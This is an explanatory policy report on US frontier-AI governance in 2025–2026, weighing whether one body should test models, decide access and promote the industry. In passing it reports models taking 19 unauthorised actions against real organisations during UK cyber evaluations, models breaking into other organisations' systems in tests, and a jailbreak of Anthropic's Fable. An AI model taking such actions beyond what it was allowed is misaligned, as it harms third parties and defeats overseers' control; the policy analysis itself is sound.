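# Should the body that evaluates frontier AI models also decide who may use them?

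## Testing models, deciding access and promoting national AI leadership

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Several governments now run centres that evaluate such models, testing what they can do, how they behave and how well their safeguards hold. The American centre is part of the Commerce Department and is now called CAISSI, its third name in three years. US officials also influence which organisations get a new model first and when everyone else gets it, under a policy meant to keep the country's AI industry ahead of its rivals.

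Some people would keep testing AI models, deciding who may use them and promoting national AI leadership within one authority. Others want a licensing body with no duty to help the industry, or want testing done by a separate body from the one that decides on release. Some do not want the government to decide at all. Much of the debate draws on older agencies that held two of these jobs at once, especially the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975.

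### One model, three jobs

In a hypothetical example, an American company lends its newly finished model, Heron, to a government laboratory for three weeks. The testers build fifty simulated corporate networks and have the model attack each one without human help. It breaks into 31, compared with 12 for the best earlier model. The testers then turn on the safeguards that the company plans to ship and find that a patient user can get around them in an afternoon. All of this is evaluation, and it ends in a written finding.

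Someone then compares the finding with a threshold. An official wrote a rule a year earlier that a model counts as high-risk if it breaks into more than half of the test networks unaided. Heron broke into 31 of the 50, so it counts as high-risk. That classification doesn't restrict Heron by itself, because somebody still has to make an access decision about whether the model may be released, to whom and when. The body that makes this decision is the gatekeeper, whether it has a formal licensing power or just enough informal influence that companies comply. It could allow general release, let banks and power companies use Heron for a month first so that they can repair their own weak points, ask for better safeguards, or hold the model back.

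Meanwhile, a trade official in another office is worried about delay. A foreign competitor will have something similar in a few months, and allied governments are choosing suppliers now, so they may choose another supplier before Heron is available. This official's job is promotion, the duty or policy of helping a national industry grow and stay ahead of other countries. It is neither careless nor improper for the official to want Heron sold quickly, because that is part of the job.

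### Findings and judgements

"Heron broke into 31 of 50 test networks" is a finding. It may mislead, because the imitation networks may be easier to break into than real ones, but another laboratory can repeat the work and discover that. "The risk of giving Heron to these users is acceptable" is a judgement that more test runs will not settle, because it depends on who the users are, how good their defences are, what they stand to gain, the consequences of a delay and who bears the loss if things go wrong. Two people can therefore agree on the test result and still disagree about release. The same result can be a reason to give a hospital's security team early access and a reason to keep the model from an extortion gang.

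Timing also matters to the judgement. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Egan, Michaels and Withers observe that a capability first shown by a frontier model soon appears in foreign models, cheaper models and open-weight models, which anyone can download. If that holds for Heron, withholding it would delay the spread of its capabilities by some months. The gatekeeper has to consider what defenders would do in that time, and skill at testing models doesn't give anyone special authority on that question.

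Testing a model cannot be completely separated from deciding who may use it. Setting the threshold at half of the networks rather than a third was a judgement, and so is choosing what to test. In *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mission statement for the American centre, the National Institute of Standards and Technology directs the testers towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Because a danger that nobody tests for produces no finding, no reform can remove all judgement from testing. But a legislature can give another body the decision on release, and perhaps the setting of the threshold.

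### Three pairings

If one body handles both testing and access, the laboratory that examined Heron also decides who may use it. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, draws a comparison with car safety, which works in a roughly similar way. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. Combining the roles means that the people deciding understand the evidence. But a body that must defend its decisions may come to favour tests that make them easy to defend, and developers may show less to a tester who can stop a sale. Egan and colleagues mention a frontier developer whose lawyers reportedly advised it against working with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because liability or regulation might follow. That is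 a single second-hand report, and the tester in question had no veto, but it suggests why developers might hold back even when the tester's role in promoting AI is not a factor.

A gatekeeper that must also promote the industry has what administrative lawyers and historians call a dual mandate. The usual fear is that an agency judged by exports will approve Heron's release too soon. The agency could also favour certain companies by giving them early access, which is worth money. But wanting to promote the industry could also make an agency more cautious. Egan and colleagues treat risk management as a precondition of American leadership in AI, and they point to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the reactor accidents that set nuclear power back for decades. Historical evidence is needed to tell which way real agencies lean.

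Combining testing with promotion can put the findings at risk, even if nobody has the power to block anything. A tester with a stake in the national lead might report bluntly on foreign models and gently, or late, on domestic ones. In September 2025 CAISI, as the American centre was then called, published a comparison of leading US models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory. According to Egan and colleagues, it found DeepSeek's models more expensive, more vulnerable to certain attacks and prone to advancing Chinese Communist Party narratives. All of that may be true, but a foreign buyer who knows that the same centre has a duty to advance American technology will still want to see the data.

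ABC News reported in November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking why in August. However, the centre's list of publications, which NIST maintains, includes draft guidance open for comment until February 2027 and work on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June and August 2026. If the centre kept reporting on Chinese models but not on others, that would fit the worry about a tester that also promotes national AI leadership. But it could also be because anyone can test an open-weight model without first asking its maker.

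These conflicts are separable, but arguments about them often treat them as one. If a duty to promote the industry corrupts access decisions, that is a reason to take the duty away from the body that decides access, but not to stop that body from testing models. If developers hide things from a tester that can veto access, that is a reason to give the veto to another body, but it leaves open whether either body may also promote the industry.

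### Duties, money and capture

All three pairings raise a conflict of duties, in which even an honest official with no shares or friends in the industry receives two lawful instructions that sometimes conflict. In a financial conflict of interest, the official stands to gain personally, for example through stock or a job offer. Regulatory capture is slower and needs no bribe. An agency comes to see matters as the industry does because it depends on the industry for information, staff and goodwill.

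The remedies also differ. Splitting an agency in two can end a conflict of duties, but it doesn't address an official's shareholdings, for which the usual remedies are divestment and recusal. It also doesn't rule out capture, since industry can capture a regulator with a single mission. Critics told ABC News that the centre's findings might be muted in deference to the tech industry. That concern is closer to capture than to a conflict of duties, so reorganising the agency might not resolve it.

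The US Tech Force, a federal programme announced at the end of 2025, lets nearly 30 AI companies place about 1,000 employees in government departments for two years each, according to a sharply critical heise online article, *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. An engineer who expects to return to the company afterwards may have a financial interest in how the department treats it, whether or not the department has a duty to promote AI.

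### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, to help the Commerce Department carry out President Biden's October executive order on AI. It belonged to NIST, the department's measurement and standards agency. Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024) reported that the institute's founding document of May 2024 set three goals, the first of which was to advance the science of AI safety. One of its two core principles, in NIST's words, was that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety".

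The U.S. AI Safety Institute had always talked about innovation too. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, spoke of "promoting safe AI innovation" in a public interview, CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*. The institute also set up an interagency taskforce to test models for national security risks. NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, listed a second purpose for it, to "strengthen American leadership in AI innovation". The Trump administration inherited that language and gave it far more weight.

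In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Days earlier the planned name had been the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), but the final name dropped "safety". Lutnick announced that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" in commercial AI while keeping the systems secure, which made the same body responsible for both testing and promotion. CAISI also took on the diplomatic task of arguing against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", as quoted in Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

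Observers differed over how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing the next day, saw a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation, and found Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory" because he promised both to uphold security standards and to free innovators from them. FedScoop judged the centre's primary role "more or less the same". Both can be right, since the testing went on much as before but the people doing it now had an explicit duty to help the industry succeed.

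The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records that President Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in an order of 29 September 2026. The centre then took its third name, and by mid-October it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its current mission includes serving as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government, assessing the state of international competition and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. NIST (2025) had already used the first of these phrases sixteen months earlier, and the centre's task of resisting foreign regulation also dates from 2025.

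The Commerce Secretary, whose department houses CAISI, also has a promotional role. A presidential order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program and made the Secretary responsible for evaluating proposals under it, according to the summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). Deleting every promotional line from CAISI's mission would therefore still leave its testers working for a cabinet member who has to promote AI exports.

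### Budget and legal powers

CAISI receives $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute. Egan and colleagues give the British figure as $88 million for the 2026 fiscal year. They think CAISI's true funding in 2024 may have been closer to $6 million. CAISI received a further $10 million from a federal modernisation fund, but such grants usually must be repaid within five years.

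The proposed budget is $59.2 million a year, most of it for a staff of 100. Pay is one obstacle to hiring them. The best-paid AI evaluation post in NIST's 2025 budget request paid $164,000, while OpenAI was offering between $200,000 and $370,000, plus equity, for work on its own evaluation team. A centre that cannot match such offers will rely on the companies for expertise, which is a common route to regulatory capture.

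CAISI has few legal powers. Under the mission NIST sets out, it can write guidelines, help industry develop voluntary standards, sign voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations, coordinate with other agencies and represent American interests abroad. The mission does not list a power to demand a model for testing, fine a developer or stop a release. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily signed agreements in 2024 that gave the institute access to their models before release. In late 2025, Egan and colleagues found that cooperation was uneven, as the latest public model documentation from Google and xAI did not explicitly mention sharing information with the government. They concluded that the centre's success depended on staying on good terms with the companies whose products it tests.

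The centre's own position is also insecure, because NIST created it at President Biden's direction and Lutnick remade it by his own decision. H.R. 9363, a bill before the House of Representatives, would change that by requiring the Commerce Secretary to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST, according to the June 2026 text from the House Science Committee (2026). Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that Executive Order 14409, signed the same month, encourages developers to give the government and some infrastructure operators 30 days of access to a new model before release.

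## How testing and access decisions came together in the United States in 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary system for testing frontier models and sharing them early. Officials began making access decisions well before that deadline. By the end of June they had caused Anthropic to switch off two models and OpenAI to hold back a third. By the autumn the government's own testers were reportedly answering to the White House.

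### Section 3 of the order

Section 3 of the order, published in full in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge. The NSA is the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, and CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security. All three must consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST. The order never mentions CAISI, the centre inside NIST that was already testing models.

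The three bodies first have to build a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set a threshold on it. A model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director (who advises the president on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials. The wording does not make it entirely clear whether the director sets the threshold, rules on each model or does both. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at breaking into networks but good at helping someone make a pathogen would not get the label.

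The order then sets out a voluntary framework. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", meaning organisations chosen to use it before general release. The 30 days end when these partners get the model, although press accounts often describe them as ending at public release. The order does not limit how long the partners then have the model to themselves, so a developer who followed the whole procedure might wait much longer than a month to sell it to everyone.

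An earlier draft of the order had proposed a 90-day window, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says Trump dropped that draft because he was concerned it would stifle innovation. It also cites media reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his White House AI post in March, opposed the order until officials shortened the window.

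Developers and the government then "collaborate" to select the trusted partners. The order gives two purposes for early access, to "promote secure innovation" and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, so the officials who help choose the partners have both promotional and protective aims. These aims will often be compatible, as when a power company uses a new model to find vulnerabilities in its own systems. But the order has no rule for cases where they conflict, or where the developer wants a partner that the government doesn't.

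Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer applies only to that section, and a general provision near the end of the order preserves departments' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

Trump opens the order by crediting America's lead to an industry that his government refuses to burden with regulation, and he makes it national policy to "promote AI innovation and security" with the private sector. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says the administration has "one goal", the rapid deployment of the best and safest technology, and denies that it is "picking winners and losers". That denial is hard to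 reconcile with a procedure for choosing who gets a valuable product early. Still, this promotional policy statement is weaker than a dual mandate written into an agency's founding law, because the president uses it to tell the NSA director what he wants without making the NSA answerable for AI sales.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and the announcement helped to prompt the order. Fable 5 was the version of Mythos 5 that the public could use. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, it had no reliable way to check users' nationality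 in real time.

Lutnick cited national security as the reason. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that his letter gave no specifics. The company understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, traces the jailbreak to security researchers at Amazon, whose chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed their findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The letter followed within about a day.

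Anthropic disputed the danger. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which it said other public models could detect without a jailbreak. Anthropic was not a neutral judge, but the public has not seen the government's technical case, and Rasser found it unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims.

The government had evidence of its own. According to Anthropic, US officials, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations took part in thousands of hours of attacks on Fable's safeguards before launch. As far as outsiders can tell, a tip from another company, rather than that testing, led to the decision to restrict the model. The Brennan Center adds that Commerce acted before the order's classified process could have existed, although the order gave the department only a consultative role in designing that process.

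The government lifted the controls in stages. In late June it restored access to Mythos 5 for a small group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards, and CAISI tested them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* relays the company's statement that CAISI's researchers found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

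Lutnick attached three conditions, according to a letter seen by Reuters and cited in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet these conditions. Lutnick said publicly that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

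For those 18 days, the Commerce Department was responsible for testing, access and promotion. Its laboratory checked the new safeguards, and the department imposed the restriction, lifted it and set terms for models that did not yet exist. Its Secretary also ran a programme to export American AI. The department nevertheless shut down one of the country's leading products worldwide, which counts against the view that a promoter will go easy on its industry. Security concerns may have outweighed promotion. A less flattering explanation is that Anthropic was out of favour. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after Anthropic insisted on limits to military uses of its models. Allies of the administration deny any connection. Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably suspect one, but his argument for reform does not rely on it.

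### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

The government turned to OpenAI two weeks after it had turned to Anthropic. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), had asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. They cited security concerns, according to a single unnamed source, and wanted the limit in place while the administration built its testing framework. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

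OpenAI confirmed most of this the following day, announcing that it was beginning with a limited preview at the government's request, for a few partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". There were around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's wording differs from the unnamed source's, and the public accounts don't settle whether the company only notified the government of its list or needed approval for it, which would have given the government a veto. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the process was not quite what the company considered optimal.

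The administration gave OpenAI "the green light for a broad launch" on 8 July, according to an Axios report from that day quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI released the model on 9 July. The administration had given security as its reason for the limit, but it published no test result or criterion to explain the clearance, so outsiders cannot say what changed in twelve days.

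A week later, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration now dictated who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then, Anthropic had itself chosen who could use Mythos, through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had run a similar initiative called Daybreak. The White House replied that participation was voluntary. At the end of June, Anthropic wrote that it was coordinating with the government to widen access among Glasswing's partners at home and abroad. This gives the CNBC account some support, but Anthropic did not say that officials could remove a partner from the list.

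### The framework that nobody outside may read

On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies at the White House to go over the framework the order had called for. The administration did not intend to publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) leaves open whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid comment from outside experts, or something else. The word "baffling" in the title comes from Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations.

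The known details of the framework come from people who were in the room or spoke to someone who was. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that it covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks, though neither term has a clear definition. Under the framework, companies should hand over models that are nearly ready to launch, and a group of administration officials, rather than a single agency, will review them. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, possibly with limits on what the developer's own staff can do with them.

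Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Their makers could benefit from facing no review, or they could lose business if customers come to prefer models that look government-approved. The gap is odd because the Chinese models that most worry U.S. policymakers are open-weight.

Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for it. In September it received 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost everything in them redacted, but saw signs that Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, and Ethan Klein, the US Chief Technology Officer, took part in the discussion. The group is continuing the case.

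The framework's effect on foreign testers is also unclear. The British institute helped test Fable before its launch, and in July it ran cyber evaluations on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful of OpenAI's three new versions. In those evaluations, according to Nolan's newsletter, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. It remains unconfirmed whether Washington has asked developers to let US agencies test before the British do. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

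### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Over the summer, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On 29 September, the White House announced an accord with the industry, alongside an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord, which contained four commitments and no dates. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" (Associated Press, via ABC News). Vice President JD Vance presented the accord as a choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

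A few days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By mid-October the task force had begun work and told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Associated Press quoted a White House statement promising that Trump would ensure continued American leadership in super intelligence for the benefit of the American people.

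The deadlines came on 3 December, after the Force met the six companies, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

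All of it is voluntary, and the audits themselves have no deadline. The companies will choose the auditors and presumably pay them. If the audits are serious, some of the checking could move outside government, but the published commitments don't give auditors a say in whether a model is released.

One of the Force's vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. Rasser recounts that during the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, Michael called the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a liar" with "a god-complex" on social media. These remarks make the Force look less impartial in setting safety deadlines for six competitors.

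### CAISSI's new reporting line

The government hired a director for the testing centre in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been standing in since.

According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information, Lutnick invited Kratsios of OSTP and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the centre at about the time of the first dismissal. By 12 October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official spoke of coordination problems.

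In November the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, citing two anonymous former officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both stories describe the centre moving closer to the White House, but they differ on how formal the arrangement is, and both rely on unnamed sources. Some observers welcomed the change because they thought a small centre close to the president might get more attention and money. Critics feared the change would politicise the centre's findings.

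Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices that asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. If The Information is right, the officials who test a model and the officials who ask its maker to wait now have the same bosses. That lets a worrying result reach a decision-maker quickly, but an evaluator with an inconvenient result has nobody else to take it to.

Publishing the centre's safety reports would be a check on this, but the centre has stopped releasing them. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, so the public has no official explanation for the halt.

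### Why critics call it licensing

The order disclaims any licensing system, in which a company would need permission before it may sell, but critics with little else in common think the country now has one anyway. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the August framework a "de facto licensing regime" made behind closed doors, and predicted that it would prove more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden. Adam Conner, who later raised the open questions about foreign governments, uses the same phrase in an article for the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

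Conner concedes that no single step amounts to a licence, but argues that officials now set the standard, influence who gets early access and say when a company may release, and that the June controls put a threat behind every later request. He also worries that an administration could abuse secret rules by making one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other's, or by holding back a company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president had invested. He presents these as possibilities and has no evidence that either has happened.

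The critics disagree about the remedy. Thierer objects to the burden and the arbitrariness. Conner wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants the work done in "a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Anthropic has the most reason to resent the June controls, but it too believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in statute.

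The administration's answer is that the system is voluntary. The order expressly rules out a licensing requirement, the fact sheet describes a partnership with industry, and the White House repeated the word "voluntary" when CNBC reported on the partner lists. For the framework and for GPT-5.6 this is formally correct, as far as anyone has shown. OpenAI received a request and agreed to it. The June controls were another matter, because Anthropic received a legal directive and complied with it as one. (Whether Commerce had the authority to issue it is a separate legal question.)

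How voluntary the other arrangements are depends on what would happen to a company that refused, and no developer is known to have done so. The Brennan Center points out that a developer could apparently release its model after 30 days even if the government's tests were unfinished or had found a problem, but would risk legal and financial retaliation. The critics' description fits Anthropic's and OpenAI's experience in June and July better than the whole industry's, since open-weight developers don't seem to need anyone's approval.

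### Who holds each job

| Job | Documented | Reported | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | The NSA, CISA and the Treasury build the cyber benchmark (White House). CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations. | CAISI tested Fable's new safeguards (Infosecurity Magazine). Several officials share the pre-release review (Nolan). | Which office runs a given review, and what it finds |
| Setting the threshold | The NSA director makes the determination, after consulting others (White House). | The August framework leaves its key terms without clear definitions (Nolan). | The threshold itself |
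| Picking early users | Developers and the government choose trusted partners together (White House). | The administration dictates the partner lists (Constantin, citing CNBC). | The criteria, the full lists and whether officials can veto a name |
| Clearing release | The order creates no duty to obtain clearance (White House). Commerce restricted and then restored Anthropic's models (Anthropic). | The administration gave GPT-5.6 a green light (Center for American Progress, quoting Axios). | Who makes the final decision, and on what grounds |
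| Promoting the industry | The order makes promotion national policy (White House). The Commerce Secretary runs an export programme, and CAISSI's mission includes US dominance of standards. | David Sacks pressed for a shorter review window (Brennan Center). | How officials weigh promotion against a bad test result |

Officially, these jobs are split among several organizations. An intelligence agency sets the threshold, a measurement centre does some of the testing, and developers help choose the users. Nobody is officially responsible for approving a release. The Atomic Energy Commission, by comparison, was a single agency. A company that wants to know whom to ask about its next model faces several offices and rules that most people cannot read.

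In practice, the same few offices keep handling these decisions. Commerce held all three jobs while the June controls lasted. The Office of the National Cyber Director and OSTP made the request about GPT-5.6, the NSA consults their heads on its determination, and both offices reportedly now help run CAISSI. Everyone involved works for a president who has declared American dominance in AI a goal. The jobs therefore belong to one authority, the executive branch under close White House direction, though not to one organisation.

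Executive agencies always answer to the president, so some of this would be true of almost any arrangement short of an independent commission. The 2026 arrangement stands out because so little separates the people who produce a finding from the people who act on it. That conclusion relies on the table's reported column, where much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials. The best way to confirm or correct it would be to publish the August framework, including the name of the office that makes the final decision.

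## The case for one body that tests, decides and promotes

Few people argue outright for one body that tests frontier models, decides who may use them and promotes the national industry. Different parts of the case for it come from people worried about scarce skills, slow decisions or competition with China, and from agencies that already combine some of these jobs.

### Scarce experts and classified evidence

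Very few people can test whether a frontier model would help someone break into a power company, and AI developers usually pay them better than governments do. Even fewer have the security clearance to compare the result with what hostile states can already do. Splitting these people among a laboratory, a licensing agency and a trade ministry might leave each with too few to do its job. A separate body deciding who may use a model would also need cleared staff to read some of the findings, since the threshold under Executive Order 14409 is classified.

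Europe's experience supports the worry about recruitment, since the EU has had trouble staffing one office and would probably have more trouble staffing two. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written before the European Commission's AI Office had found a head for its safety unit, blamed low pay, slow hiring and pressure to represent the member states. By July 2026 the Office had 145 staff, according to a Commission official cited in Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The AI safety team had 38 of them and the regulation and compliance team had 34. The Commission wants another 38 posts in the 2027 budget. Even with those posts, the Office would be well short of the 160 supervisory staff that the think tank Pour Demain recommends it have by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office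 Actually Have?*.

Authority can also end up separated from expertise. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* criticises the June order for this. The Treasury leads a new clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, while the departments with much of the government's cyber expertise are only consulted. The order also gives the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, a role in designating covered frontier models, which CSIS reads as a preference for political over technical judgement.

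But a gatekeeper needs only enough experts to question a laboratory's report, which takes fewer people than producing one. It could borrow them from the laboratory for a year or two. The shortage of experts is also a better reason to join testing with access decisions than to add promotion. Selling AI to allied governments requires knowledge of export finance and foreign procurement, and skill at breaking a model's safeguards is of little use for that. In the EU's office, about half of the staff work outside the safety and compliance teams, so adding promotion to the same office has not made the same experts do both jobs.

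Promotion might also help testers gain access to models, because companies may share more of their work with a centre that is useful to them. This argument has some force while access is voluntary, as it is for CAISSI, which cannot compel a company to hand over a model. The EU relies on a legal right instead, so its evaluators have less need for companies' goodwill. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, the Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that run it. It can also make a developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

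### Acting quickly on a test result

If the company behind Heron, the hypothetical model, repaired its safeguards overnight, a laboratory that also made the access decision could test the repair and clear the model without referring the case to another body. Something like this happened in June, when CAISI tested Anthropic's improved safeguards and CAISI's parent department lifted the export controls. In October, Reuters reported a White House official's complaint about coordination problems, and the official seems to have had a similar advantage in mind.

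European law also lets the Commission act quickly. In urgent cases it can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market on a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the law. The evaluators work in the same office as the officials who would prepare such an order.

The June episode is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The testers may have helped the government lift the controls quickly, but the government had imposed them quickly because of a tip from another company. A separate laboratory could also report an alarming result within hours if the law required it. A second office mostly adds time for somebody to disagree, which might have been useful in June, since Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no specifics.

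A few days matter more when the government can't undo a mistake. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it. The argument from speed is therefore strongest for open-weight models, which the August framework appears to leave out. Even for those models, it supports combining testing with decisions about access, but not adding a duty to promote the industry, which would give the official one more thing to weigh before acting.

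### One office to hold to account

When several offices share a decision, each can blame another. The laboratory can say that it only ran the tests, the gatekeeper that it relied on the laboratory, and the trade ministry that it only gave advice. This is easy under the present American arrangement, in which nobody is officially responsible for approving a release. The head of a single body could not shift blame in this way. Under any system, somebody has to trade safety against growth, and supporters of a single body would rather have a named official do it openly than have rival departments settle it between themselves.

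Having a single body to question does not guarantee an answer, and there is still no official explanation for the testing centre's silence about its reports. A merged body can also make a trade-off harder to see, because outsiders may learn only the decision when the testers work for the person who makes it. When the testers work elsewhere, they record their finding in a separate document, and the gatekeeper has to explain any departure from it.

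Procedure probably matters more than the number of offices. A developer that the Commission could fine can see the preliminary findings, has at least 21 days to reply and can request access to the file. That access does not cover the Commission's internal documents, so the developer would not see whether the AI Office's innovation staff had urged its safety staff to go easy on a company or be hard on a competitor. Accountability is therefore a reason to have one identifiable gatekeeper, but it does not settle who should do the testing or give a reason for the gatekeeper to promote AI as well.

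### Closeness to the president

Supporters of moving CAISI's officials towards the White House hope the move will bring attention and money. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News names none of these supporters, but their hope is reasonable. A centre with a tiny budget and no permanent head is easy to ignore, and OpenAI had already asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Britain offers some encouragement, since its much richer institute began in 2023 as a taskforce whose chairman reported directly to the prime minister.

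The American results are limited so far. Seven months after Lutnick's reported invitation to Kratsios and Cairncross, the centre still had the same budget and an acting director. That isn't decisive, because Congress controls the money and moves slowly. The larger objection is that a president who pays attention to a testing centre may also try to influence its findings. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts", which is hard to reconcile with a laboratory that reports to political appointees.

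A president could give the centre money and attention without giving it any say over releases or any duty to promote the industry. So the centre doesn't need to combine testing with either role to be close to the president.

### Counting the cost of delay

A duty to promote AI is most useful in making an agency take delay seriously. The public may blame a safety regulator for a disaster, but it seldom notices when a useful product arrives a year late. If Heron could help hospitals find security holes in their networks, each month of delay leaves those holes open. Foreign buyers may also choose a Chinese model and keep it. An agency that is also responsible for national leadership in AI has to care about these losses because they count against its record.

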